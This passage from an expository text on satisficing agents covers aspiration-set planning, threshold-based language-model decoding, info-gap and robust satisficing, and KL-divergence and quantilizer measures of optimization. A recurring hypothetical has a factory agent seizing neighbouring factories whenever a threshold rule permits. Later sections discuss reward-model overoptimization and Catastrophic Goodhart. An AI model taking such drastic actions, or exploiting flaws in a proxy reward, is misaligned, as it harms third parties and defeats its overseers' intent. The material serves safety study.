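A designer can also put upper limits on some criteria. The planning algorithm of Dima and colleagues can keep one expected total within an interval, and it works with any number of criteria. The designer specifies a convex region, called the aspiration set, and the agent has to keep its vector of expected totals inside it. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The criteria needn't be things the designer wants more of, and the region can reflect any exchange rates the designer has between them. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each.

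Each state of the world has a feasibility set, which contains every vector of expected totals the agent could still achieve from there. Each action the agent might take next has a similar set. These sets are convex because the agent can randomize between policies. Their shapes can be complicated, so the algorithm replaces each one with a simpler shape inside it, whose corners are the expected totals of reference policies. It uses one more reference policy than there are criteria, so with two criteria the simpler shape is a triangle.

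At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It picks one action freely, and one more for each corner of the simpler shape, from the actions that lie in that corner's direction.
2. For each of these actions, it shifts and shrinks the aspiration set to fit what is feasible after the action.
3. It finds probabilities for the actions that keep the average of these smaller sets inside the current aspiration set, and gives the freely chosen action as much probability as it can.
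4. It draws an action, observes the next state and works out a new aspiration set for that state.

Suppose the owner wants an expected 9 to 11 widgets and 2 to 4 hours of noise a day. The agent can leave the factory idle, use a quiet process that makes 12 widgets with 2 hours of noise, or use a noisy process that makes 12 with 8 hours. If its free choice is the noisy process, it can give that process a probability of at most 5/12. It then uses the quiet process with probability 1/3 and leaves the factory idle with probability 1/4. The expected result is 9 widgets and 4 hours of noise, the fewest widgets and the most noise the owner permits.

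Step 4 adjusts the aspiration to the state the agent reaches. With one criterion, suppose the agent needs an expected 10 widgets from an action that is equally likely to lead to a good state, where it can still make 8 to 20 widgets, or a bad one, where it can make 0 to 8. The average range is 4 to 14, and 10 is 60% of the way up. The agent therefore aims 60% of the way up the range in whichever state it reaches, which means 15.2 widgets in the good state and 4.8 in the bad one, for an average of 10. With more criteria, the agent keeps the same relative position between the corners of the simpler shape, then shrinks the aspiration set around that point if the set doesn't fit.

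At every step, the new aspirations average out to a result inside the previous aspiration set. Applying this from the last step back to the first shows that the expected totals lie in the region the designer specified. This guarantee assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct, that the agent never returns to an earlier state, and that the region overlaps the simpler shape at the start.

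The computation is manageable because the agent never has to search through all possible policies. Preparation time grows linearly with the number of possible transitions between states, and the time for each later decision grows linearly with the number of actions and polynomially with the number of criteria. These growth rates exclude the search for suitable reference policies, for which Dima and colleagues have no proven bound. In simulations with d = 1 to 8 criteria, this search needed fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average.

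The guarantee covers expected totals, not individual outcomes. In the noise example, the agent makes either 12 widgets or none, so no single day falls in the range of 9 to 11. The designer can partly correct this by using events as criteria. Each event is scored 1 or 0, like the step function, so its expected total is its probability. The owner could then require at least a 0.9 chance of making 10 widgets and at most a 0.001 chance of a seizure. Running a normal batch every day meets both requirements. The limit on seizures exists only because the owner thought to list them.

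For the free choice, Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that stay close to a default policy, perhaps one learned from people, or that keep the agent out of states where it could make the world very unpredictable. They advise against maximizing any such safety measure. Instead, the agent would add the measures into one penalty g(a) for each action a, and pick actions at random with probabilities proportional to

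exp(−βg(a))

where a higher β makes it avoid penalized actions more strictly. They compare this with quantilizing, on the grounds that a randomly chosen action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. How unlikely depends on the list of actions, as with any random choice among options. The free choice may also get little probability if it leads far from the aspiration set, and the agent then mostly takes the other actions it picked to balance it.

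### Thresholds in language-model decoding

Designers of language models face a similar problem with several criteria, because they want answers that are both helpful and harmless. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to decoding, the process by which a model generates an answer one token, or short piece of text, at a time. Its method, SITAlign, uses separate reward models to score the answer on each criterion. It maximizes the expected score on one criterion and requires the others to reach thresholds:

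maximize E[r₁] − βD, subject to E[rᵢ] ≥ tᵢ for each other criterion i

Here rᵢ is the score on criterion i that the method predicts for the finished answer. D measures how far the token probabilities move from those of the original model, the reference distribution, and β sets how heavily the method penalizes that movement. Only the secondary criteria have thresholds, so the method still maximizes the main one, although the penalty on D limits this maximization.

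To see whether a threshold was reasonable, the researchers had a small model, Zephyr-7B, generate 20 answers to each test question. A reward model scored the answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged whether each one was harmless. Over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher passed GPT-4's check. This supports using −12 as a threshold, but up to one in ten of the answers that meet it may be harmful.

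At each step, SITAlign considers ten candidate tokens and estimates the final scores that each would lead to. It then raises the probability of tokens with a high value of

r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λₖrₖ

where each λᵢ is a multiplier that measures how much the threshold on criterion i restricts the choice. If the threshold isn't restrictive, λᵢ is 0. Calculating the multipliers exactly would take too long during decoding, so the method approximates them, and an approximate multiplier can leave a threshold unmet.

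The experiments compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted combination of the scores. Both had to match or beat a baseline model on the secondary criterion in at least half of GPT-4's comparisons. On a dataset of safety-related questions, SITAlign improved on the weighted method by 22.3% in how often its answers matched or beat the baseline for helpfulness. With humour as the secondary criterion, the improvement was about 10%. The weighted method did better on the secondary criteria, as expected, since its objective rewarded further improvement in them.

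Raising the harmlessness threshold made SITAlign's answers less helpful, while the gain in harmlessness levelled off. This suggests that maximizing harmlessness would add little on this measure. But matching a baseline half the time is a modest standard of safety if the baseline itself gives harmful answers. The paper leaves open whether thresholds reduce over-optimization of reward models.

Later work has concentrated on meeting the limits more reliably. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) studies a system that generates several complete answers and selects the one with the highest value of

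r − λc

where r is helpfulness and c is harm. The designer sets a limit on expected harm, and the method, LARA, calibrates λ to meet it. In tests with Llama and Qwen models, values of λ below the calibrated one broke the limit, while higher values met it but gave up helpfulness unnecessarily. The multiplier is an exchange rate between helpfulness and harm. The designer doesn't have to choose it directly, but the choice of limit determines it.

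Because the limit applies to an average, it also allows a few very harmful answers. An owner who objects to these needs a limit on each answer or on the probability of serious harm.

*MultiRisk* (2025) maximizes helpfulness subject to three limits, two on kinds of harm and one on uncertainty. It sets its thresholds using 500 calibration examples and tests them on 500 others. Across a wide range of limits, it kept all three risks under control and reduced helpfulness less than an earlier method did. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also maximizes one criterion subject to several thresholds, but does so during training. Thresholds set in training are harder to change afterwards, whereas a decoding method can use a stricter limit for one user than for another without retraining the model.

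## Robust satisficing when probabilities are unknown

So far, the factory agent has either known the probability of every result or been able to learn it by repeated trials. Suppose it now has to choose between two new processes that are sensitive to the building's temperature. Its best estimate of the temperature is 20 degrees, but nobody knows how likely that estimate is to be wrong, or by how much. Decision theorists call this severe uncertainty. The agent can't choose the process most likely to make 10 widgets, because it has no probabilities to compare.

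*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) recommends a different rule for such cases, called robust satisficing. In one of its examples, the best information might indicate that sea level will rise 1 centimetre per decade, but nobody knows how wrong that figure is. A planner can still ask how large the error could be before each policy stops giving acceptable results, then choose the policy that tolerates the largest error.

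### Ben-Haim's info-gap model

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory makes the rule exact. The name refers to the gap between what an agent knows and what it would need to know to evaluate its options. The model has four ingredients:

- an estimate ũ of some unknown quantity u
- a set U(α) for each size of error α, containing every value of u that the agent considers at that horizon. U(0) contains only the estimate, and each set includes all the smaller ones.
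- the reward R(q, u) from option q when the true value is u
- a required reward r

The robustness of an option is the largest horizon at which it still meets the requirement everywhere:

α̂(q, r) = the largest α for which R(q, u) ≥ r for every u in U(α)

The agent chooses the option with the highest robustness.

In the factory, let U(α) contain every temperature within α degrees of 20. A fast process makes 12 widgets at 20 degrees and 4 fewer for each degree above or below that. A slow process makes 11 at 20 degrees and 1 fewer for each degree. The fast process meets the requirement if 12 − 4α ≥ r, and the slow one if 11 − α ≥ r, so their robustness is (12 − r)/4 and 11 − r, respectively.

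| Required output | Robustness of the fast process | Robustness of the slow process | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 degrees | 1 degree | Slow |
| 10.67 | 0.33 degrees | 0.33 degrees | Either |
| 11.5 | 0.125 degrees | Fails even at 20 degrees | Fast |

The choice reverses at a required output of about 10.67, where both processes tolerate an error of a third of a degree. An agent that trusted its estimate completely would always pick the fast process, but a robust satisficer picks it only above this output, where the slow process has little or no margin for error.

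Comparing robustness is harder when the errors are of different kinds. Suppose a third process is unaffected by temperature but tolerates an error of only 2 percentage points in the purity of the metal. Whether it is more robust than a process that tolerates an error of 1 degree depends on how many percentage points of purity the designer treats as equivalent to a degree. The designer decides this by choosing the shape of the sets U(α), without probabilities to guide the choice.

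The requirement is a threshold, but the agent maximizes its margin of safety above it. For example, seizing the neighbouring factories might yield 1,000 widgets at the estimated temperature of 20 degrees, and 100 fewer for each degree of error in the estimate. If the agent requires 10 widgets, that plan's robustness is 9.9 degrees, and the agent seizes the factories.

### Is it a form of maximin?

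Ben-Haim presents info-gap theory as radically different from all existing theories of decision under uncertainty. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, Sniedovich (2007) replies that it is a special case of the best-known of these theories, Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case.

His proof treats the horizon as part of the decision. The agent names an option q and a horizon α. An imaginary opponent, Nature, then picks any u in U(α), and the agent's score is

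φ(q, α, u) = α if R(q, u) ≥ r, and 0 otherwise

Nature tries to make the score as low as possible. If some value in U(α) breaks the requirement, Nature picks it and the score is 0. If none does, the score is α. The best horizon to name for option q is therefore the largest one at which the requirement holds throughout, which is α̂(q, r). Maximizing over the options as well gives

max over q and α of [min over u in U(α) of φ(q, α, u)] = max over q of α̂(q, r)

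The left side is a maximin problem and the right side is the info-gap rule. For example, with a requirement of 10 and the slow process, an agent that names 1 degree scores 1. If it names 1.5 degrees, Nature picks 21.5 degrees and the output is 9.5, so the score is 0.

According to Sniedovich, Ben-Haim replies that an info-gap model has no worst case, so it can't be maximin. An unlimited range of possibilities does lack a worst case, since a larger error could always do more damage. But the proof needs only a worst case within each set U(α), and the definition of robustness already relies on one. Schwartz and colleagues call minimax, or planning against the worst case, "a kind of cousin" of robust satisficing. They say that a person can't always specify the worst outcome, and that a robust satisficer seeks a good enough result across many possible futures instead of insuring against the worst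 one.

The proof is more informative than the observation that every satisficer maximizes an indicator function, because anyone can write down the score φ without first knowing which options are acceptable. But φ is measured in degrees, not widgets. To apply maximin to widgets directly, the agent would need to know how far the temperature might stray. If it can stray by 0.2 degrees, the worst outputs are 11.2 for the fast process and 10.8 for the slow one, so the agent picks the fast process. If it can stray by 1 degree, the worst outputs are 8 for the fast process and 10 for the slow one, so the agent picks the slow process.

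The two rules still agree in a looser sense. For any requirement that some option can meet, there is a range of error for which maximin applied to widgets would make the same choice as robust satisficing. This is the range over which the most robust option only just meets the requirement, since every less robust option falls short somewhere within it. In practice, the rules differ in what the owner has to supply. Maximin requires a range of error, while robust satisficing requires only a target, and an owner may know that a customer needs 10 widgets without having any idea how far the temperature might stray.

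Engineers use this connection. Xiong, Boskos and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Operation of Distribution Networks*, apply a version of info-gap theory to electricity networks with uncertain demand and renewable generation. They show that their problem is equivalent to a family of worst-case problems, one for each level of confidence, and solve it by searching over those levels.

### The quality of the estimate

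Sniedovich's second objection is that the analysis examines only values near the estimate. The slow process fails at just over 1 degree from the estimate, so its robustness is the same whether the temperature could range from 15 to 25 degrees or from −50 to 100. Under severe uncertainty the estimate is probably poor, so Sniedovich sees no reason to expect a plan that works near the estimate to work near the true value. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* identifies this kind of robustness with an older concept, the radius of stability, which measures how far a system can move from a given point before it stops behaving acceptably.

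Sniedovich's example is an investor who divides a budget between two securities and requires a return of 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60% in the first security and has a robustness of 7.2. If they are 20 and 20, the most robust plan is an even split, with a robustness of 14.1. An investor with no good reason to prefer either pair of estimates therefore has no good reason to prefer either plan. If the investor does have solid grounds for an estimate, he argues, the uncertainty isn't severe.

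How much this matters depends on the options. With a requirement of 10, the fast process succeeds from 19.5 to 20.5 degrees and the slow one from 19 to 21. The slow process succeeds whenever the fast one does, so it is at least as likely to succeed under every probability distribution, however bad the estimate. In this case, ranking the processes by robustness is sound even without any probabilities.

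The ranking is harder to defend when neither option's range of success contains the other's. Suppose process A works only from 19 to 21 degrees, while process B works at every temperature from 0 to 40 except between 20.5 and 20.6. A has a robustness of 1 degree and B of 0.5, so the agent chooses A, although B works at far more temperatures. Someone who endorses that choice must think that temperatures near 20 are considerably more plausible than the rest, which is a judgment about likelihood even if it involves no numbers.

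In the investor's problem, judging portfolios by robustness can give the same answer as judging them by probability. For the sets that Ben-Haim uses there, a portfolio's robustness is its estimated return minus the required return, divided by a measure of the portfolio's exposure to errors. If the shape of the sets matches the variances and covariances of the returns, that measure is the standard deviation, and robustness becomes the ratio that Roy's safety-first investor maximizes. If returns are also normally distributed, the most robust portfolio is the one most likely to meet the requirement. Schwartz and colleagues note that under certain conditions increasing robustness is equivalent to increasing the probability of a satisfactory result. But an investor who knows the variances and covariances is no longer severely uncertain.

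### Robust satisficing as a standard of rationality

Simon recommended satisficing to people who lack the time or computing power to find the best option. Schwartz and colleagues make the stronger claim that robust satisficing can be the right standard even for an agent with unlimited computing power, because computation can't supply probabilities that the evidence doesn't support.

"What Makes a Good Decision?" (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) gives the example of a student choosing among colleges. The usual advice is to score each college on everything that matters, weight the scores by importance and pick the highest total. But the scores are guesses, the student's interests may change, and nobody can predict whether she will get along with her roommate. She may be deceiving herself if she assigns probabilities to all this. The paper suggests that she ask which college would still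 be satisfactory if her guesses turned out to be badly wrong. Similarly, someone saving for retirement could ask which investments would produce $1 million under the widest range of conditions, instead of which have the highest expected return.

A critic could object that judging one college more robust than another already requires probabilities. One answer is that it is enough to count what can go wrong. If Brown has three biologists in the student's field and Swarthmore has one, Brown can lose more of them before it becomes an unacceptable choice. This works if departures are similar events at both colleges. But the count would be misleading if Brown's three biologists all depended on the same expiring grant, and noticing this requires some view about which departures are likely to happen together.

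Another objection is that the student could count robustness as part of utility and then maximize utility. Schwartz and colleagues reply that confidence in an outcome is not itself an outcome: "you can deposit cash in the bank, but not confidence." If someone does add a measure of risk to the utility function, the estimate of that risk may also be wrong, so they would have the agent satisfice the new function and maximize its robustness. They answer the worry that this leads to endless doubts about models by saying that people must at some point be willing to judge what they know and what they don't.

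They accept that a robust satisficer still maximizes its confidence in a good enough outcome. Their case is strongest when the requirement comes from outside, such as a debt to repay or a minimum amount of food. A student has no such figure for a satisfactory education. The figure can matter, since raising the requirement from 10 to 11.5 widgets in the factory example reverses the choice.

### Counting the futures in which an option is good enough

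*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines a related norm from Robust Decision Making, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term policy. Analysts simulate each policy in many possible futures and look for a policy that performs acceptably in most of them. In one study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, the futures came from 1,611 combinations of assumptions. Instead of counting futures, analysts can count how many of the probability distributions compatible with the evidence give a policy an acceptable expected value.

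Mogensen and Thorstad first consider whether this counting brings probabilities back in. Suppose an agent has three models of the climate and gives them equal weight. Two put the chance that a policy succeeds at 0.9 and the third puts it at 0.3. If the weights are the probabilities that each model is correct, the agent is committed to an overall chance of

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3 = 0.7

and it has the single probability that deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out.

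They suggest replying that, on some philosophical views, weak evidence makes it right to have no precise probability, so none of the three distributions is the correct one. The weights then measure how much of the set supports a policy, not how likely each distribution is to be correct. But researchers in the field often describe the correct probabilities as unknown, which implies that they exist. The reply also doesn't work for counting futures, because exactly one future will happen.

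They next ask why an agent should look for the policy that is acceptable under the most distributions rather than the one that is best under the most. The second rule is the domain criterion, which M. K. Starr proposed in 1966. They compare it to an election in which each distribution votes for the policy that is best under it. Suppose a carbon tax alone is best under 40% of the distributions and combining the tax with a subsidy is best under 60%, so the combination wins. If the combination comes in two versions with different subsidies, and each is best under 30%, the tax alone wins. Counting the distributions under which each policy is acceptable resembles approval voting, where each voter can support several candidates, so the same distribution can count towards both versions.

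This protection requires a fixed threshold. In Robust Decision Making, a policy usually counts as acceptable if its regret is small, meaning it does nearly as well as the best available policy in the same future. Adding a policy can then change which others are acceptable, just as adding the seizure disqualifies every ordinary plan when the threshold is based on distance from the best. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold for this reason, and also because an outcome can be just as catastrophic when no policy could have prevented it.

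They draw no firm conclusion. Approval voting avoids one fault of the domain criterion, but another voting method that uses no threshold might be better than both. They also suggest treating robust satisfactoriness as necessary but not sufficient for a rational choice, so an agent could still reject an option that is worse than another in every respect. They describe the norm as maximizing only in a shallow sense, comparable to adding up points for and against an option. Even so, a factory agent following it would seize the neighbouring factories if that plan reached 10 widgets in one more simulated future than a normal batch did.

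### Fixing a target and minimizing fragility

An agent often has some data, but too little to trust. The plan that looks best in a small sample tends to do worse than the sample suggests, because part of its apparent advantage is probably luck. This problem is known as the optimizer's curse. *Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2021) addresses it by fixing a target and limiting how quickly performance can fall below that target as the true distribution moves away from the data.

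Let P̂ be the distribution of past data, τ the target, and Δ(P, P̂) the distance between P̂ and another distribution P. They mainly use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a certain 20 degrees to a certain 21 is a distance of 1. They state the model for costs. For output, the agent chooses the option x with the smallest k ≥ 0 such that

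E_P[R(x, u)] ≥ τ − kΔ(P, P̂) for every possible distribution P

The number k is the option's fragility. It is 0 if the option meets the target under every distribution and infinite if the option misses the target even under P̂.

Suppose the data all indicate 20 degrees and the temperature must stay between 18 and 22. The fast process then makes 4 widgets at worst. With a target of 10, it falls 6 widgets short for 2 degrees of error, so its fragility is 3.

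| Target | Robustness of fast and slow | Info-gap choice | Fragility of fast and slow | Least fragile choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 and 1 | Slow | 3 and 0.5 | Slow |
| 10.8 | 0.3 and 0.2 | Fast | 3.4 and 0.9 | Slow |
| 11.5 | 0.125 and none | Fast | 3.75 and infinite | Fast |

The rules disagree at 10.8. The fast process tolerates slightly more error before it misses the target, but its output then falls four times as quickly. Info-gap robustness measures only how much error is tolerated before the first miss, while fragility covers the whole range from 18 to 22 degrees. Fragility therefore partly answers Sniedovich's complaint about locality, although it still measures errors from the estimate.

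*Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) connects the two rules by allowing a shortfall of up to (kd)ᵖ at distance d from the estimate. With p = 1, the allowed shortfall grows in proportion to d, as in the model of Long and colleagues. As p approaches infinity, the choice approaches that of a rule that, like info-gap, guarantees the target up to some distance and nothing beyond it. At a target of 10.8, the factory agent picks the slow process when p is below about 4.4 and the fast one above that.

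Two actions can also have the same fragility. With a target of 9, the slow process succeeds at every temperature in the range, so its fragility is 0. Seizing the factories also has a fragility of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. With a target of 10, the slow process has a fragility of 0.5 and seizing the factories still has a fragility of 0, so the agent seizes them.

### How it differs from robust optimization

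Robust optimization is the usual alternative. The designer specifies how far the true distribution might be from the data, and the agent chooses the option whose worst case within that distance is best. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) applies both methods to a seller who is unsure what buyers will pay. It recommends robust optimization for sellers who care mainly about revenue and robust satisficing for those with a target to meet.

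Long and colleagues use a stocking problem to show how robust optimization can give too little protection. An owner has four shops that each need between 0 and 10 widgets, with a best estimate of zero. Widgets cost £1 each if ordered now and £2 each in an emergency. If the owner assumes that total demand won't exceed 10, the robust optimization solution is to order nothing, which costs at most £20. Ordering stock for any shop raises the worst-case cost, because all the demand might arise at another shop.

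With a cost target of £20, robust satisficing spends the whole £20 on sending 5 widgets to each shop. The first 5 widgets a shop needs then add nothing to the cost, and each further one adds £2. The added cost therefore never averages more than £1 per widget demanded, so the fragility is 1, compared with 1.5 for ordering nothing. If every shop needs 10 widgets, the total cost is £60 with the early order and £80 without it. If the estimate was right, the early order wastes £20.

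The two methods can therefore choose from different sets of options. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) constructs cases where the robust satisficing choice is not optimal for robust optimization at any level of uncertainty. The same thing happens in the factory example if we add a medium process that makes 11.2 widgets at 20 degrees and loses 2 per degree. At every size of error, either the fast or the slow process has a better worst case than the medium one. But with a target of 11.1, the slow process misses the target even if the estimate is correct, the fast one has a fragility of 3.55 and the medium one has a fragility of 1.95. The agent therefore chooses the medium process, while an info-gap agent would choose the fast one.

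### What the data can guarantee

Long and colleagues prove that the true expected cost of a plan with fragility k is unlikely to exceed the target by much. For S independent observations of N uncertain quantities, and a distance r of at most 1,

P(true expected cost > τ + kr) ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ S rᵐ), where m is the larger of N and 2

The result requires extreme values to be sufficiently rare, and the constants c₁ and c₂ are hard to estimate. It supports minimizing k, because a smaller k tightens the limit τ + kr whatever the constants are. In the paper's numerical studies of investment and stocking problems, robust satisficing performed better than robust optimization on new data by a variety of measures.

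*Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) adds a lower limit, which gives a confidence interval for both the best achievable loss and the true loss of the chosen plan. The limits weaken as the number of uncertain quantities grows. With r = 0.5, increasing that number from two to ten reduces rᵐ from 0.25 to about 0.001, so the same guarantee would require 256 times as much data even if the constants stayed the same. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) still describes the statistical analysis of robust satisficing as underexplored and criticizes earlier limits for this dependence on the number of quantities.

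Other researchers have extended the method to machine learning. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) uses it to train classifiers, including deep neural networks, for applications where some mistakes have serious consequences. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applies it to decisions that depend on uncertain predictions.

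These guarantees mostly concern expected performance, so a plan could meet its target on average but miss it on many days. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) instead limits actual violations in proportion to how far the prediction was off. Under this rule, a factory that missed its target on a day when the temperature was exactly as predicted would have infinite fragility, even if its average output was well above the target.

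## Measuring how much each definition limits optimization

A normal batch and a seizure can meet the same threshold, so knowing that an agent satisfices isn't enough to determine how far it departs from ordinary conduct. The reference distribution, which describes the human manager's habits, provides a baseline for measuring that departure. The two common measures are both in bits.

### Two measures

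One way is to ask how rarely the manager does at least as well. Add up the reference probability of every plan that scores at least as high as the chosen plan x, then count how many times 1 has to be halved to reach that share. Each halving is one bit:

bits(x) = −log₂ P(a plan drawn from the reference distribution scores at least as high as x)

In the factory, plans at least as good as a normal batch have a total probability of 0.70, so a normal batch counts as 0.51 bits. The small batch counts as 0 bits and the gamble as 3.32. The seizure counts as 9.97 bits, because plans at least as good as it have a total probability of one in a thousand, and it takes about ten halvings to get there from 1.

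This measure doesn't distinguish optimization from luck. The manager's choice to seize the neighbouring factories, which happens one day in a thousand, also counts as 9.97 bits. The manager averages 0.65 bits a day just by following the habits that define the baseline.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, avoids this problem by comparing all of the agent's choice probabilities Q(x) with the reference probabilities P(x):

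D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/P(x)]

The divergence is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose an observer uses the daily records to work out whether the agent or the manager is in charge. Each record x multiplies the odds in favour of the agent by Q(x)/P(x), and the divergence, in bits, is the average base-2 logarithm of this factor when the agent is in charge. At 1 bit a day, ten days of records typically favour the agent by about a thousand to one.

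If the agent always chooses the same plan, the divergence is −log₂ P(x), which is 9.97 bits for the seizure. But KL divergence measures how unusual the agent's behavior is, whether or not it serves the objective. An agent that always runs a small batch has a divergence of 1.74 bits, although no plan in the table has a lower mean. An agent that always leaves the factory idle has an infinite divergence, because the manager never does that.

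### The factory agents compared

The table shows the KL divergence for several of the agents discussed so far. The last column gives the largest factor by which each agent raises any plan's probability above the manager's.

| Agent | Chance of seizure | KL divergence in bits | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 10, sampling from the reference distribution | 0.0014 | 0.51 | 1.43 |
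| Quantilizer with q = 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.53 | 2 |
| At least a 0.9 chance of 10 widgets, sampling from the reference distribution | 0.0017 | 0.73 | 1.66 |
| Mean of at least 10, always a normal batch | 0 | 0.74 | 1.67 |
| Mean of at least 10, equal chances | 0.33 | 3.09 | 333 |
| Mean of at least 10, always the seizure | 1 | 9.97 | 1,000 |

An expected-utility threshold of 10 therefore permits anything from 0.51 to 9.97 bits, depending on the selection rule. To see why 0.51 is the minimum, let P_S be the reference distribution restricted to the acceptable set S. For any agent that chooses only acceptable plans,

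D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P_S) + log₂[1/P(S)]

The first term is 0 only if the agent samples from P_S, and the second is log₂(1/0.70), or 0.51. Raising the threshold shrinks the acceptable set and increases the second term. If the threshold is above 12 widgets, only the seizure is acceptable, so every selection rule has a divergence of 9.97 bits. Agents that maximize expected widgets, capped widgets or the chance of success also have a divergence of 9.97 bits, because they all choose the seizure.

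A quantilizer has a divergence of at most log₂(1/q), which is 1 bit when q is 0.5. It reaches this maximum when its cutoff falls exactly between two plans. In the factory, the cutoff falls within the normal batch, and the agent treats all normal batches alike, so its divergence is only 0.53 bits. If it could rank different versions of the normal batch, it would run only the best two-thirds of them, by reference probability, and its divergence would be 1 bit.

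### Why a small divergence can permit harm

Suppose another agent seizes the neighbouring factories one day in ten and otherwise follows the manager's habits. Its divergence is

0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.999) = 0.53 bits

This divergence is the same as the quantilizer's to two decimal places, but the agent seizes the factories 50 times as often. A designer who told an agent to maximize expected widgets with a divergence of at most 0.53 bits would get almost exactly this behaviour, because the seizure yields far more widgets than any other plan. The divergence is an average, so a large increase in the probability of one rare plan can add very little to it if the plan remains fairly rare.

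Language-model developers face this problem when they train a model with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. They often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep the trained model's answers in the range where the predictions are accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

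For example, suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference distribution. An agent could raise that probability to 10/t. These cases would then contribute an average reward of at least 10, however large t is, because each is worth more than t. The divergence would be at most

(10/t) log₂(10t)

The divergence is 0.13 bits when t is 1,000 and about 0.0002 bits when t is a million. The agent can therefore gain the same reward with almost no divergence by aiming at more and more extreme cases. With a light-tailed reward, where the chance of exceeding t is 2⁻ᵗ, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 bits.

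Extreme rewards are dangerous when they are mistakes. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the sum of true value and error. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, some agents have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and near-zero divergence from the reference model, yet achieve no more true value than it does. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty on divergence raises true value without limit.

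The paper also covers a satisficer that chooses at random, in proportion to the reference distribution, among options whose proxy reward reaches a threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail, the satisficer's average true value eventually returns to the reference average as the threshold rises, because options that pass a very high threshold most likely do so through one enormous error. With sufficiently light-tailed errors, average true value keeps rising with the threshold. In the heavy-tailed case, the satisficer ends up no worse than the reference on average, so the result doesn't by itself predict damage. Damage follows if the options with extreme errors are also destructive, as the seizure is.

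Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence of heavy-tailed errors by scoring 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The scores were approximately normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would take about 19 bits and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But texts from one chat model may not resemble what a stronger optimizer would find, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality.

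Limiting the factor by which any option's probability can rise avoids the problem. If the factor is 2, an event with probability 1/t² can rise to at most 2/t², so extreme cases contribute at most twice as much as before. This is why a quantilizer's bound on expected cost holds even for harms that nobody has measured. Limiting the factor to 1/q also limits the KL divergence to log₂(1/q), because no logarithm in the average can exceed that, but a limit on KL divergence doesn't limit the factor.

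### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to apply a reward model, generates n answers from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it needs no extra training and works with almost any model. A larger n applies more optimization pressure.

If no two answers have the same score, the KL divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u under this density is −1/n, so

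D = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Papers on this subject usually use natural logarithms, which give the divergence in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). It is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and 10 for n = 60,000. When answers can tie, the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence.

Best-of-n sampling also limits each answer's probability to at most n times its probability in a single draw, because an answer must appear among the n draws to be chosen. If the factory agent asked ten managers for a plan and took the one with the highest mean, it would seize the neighbouring factories 1% of the time, ten times as often as one manager would. With 1,000 managers, it would do so 63% of the time. The agent's divergence with ten managers is 1.49 bits, below the 2.02 given by the formula, because different managers often propose the same plan.

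### How true quality falls as the proxy rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as n grows. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then selected answers by proxy score and checked their gold scores.

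The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy model and its data. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

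If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing a higher proxy score always raises the expected gold score, but by less than the proxy score rises. When the gold score and the noise have equal variance, the expected gold score rises half as much. The fall in gold score therefore requires another kind of error, such as answers that score well because of a flaw in the proxy.

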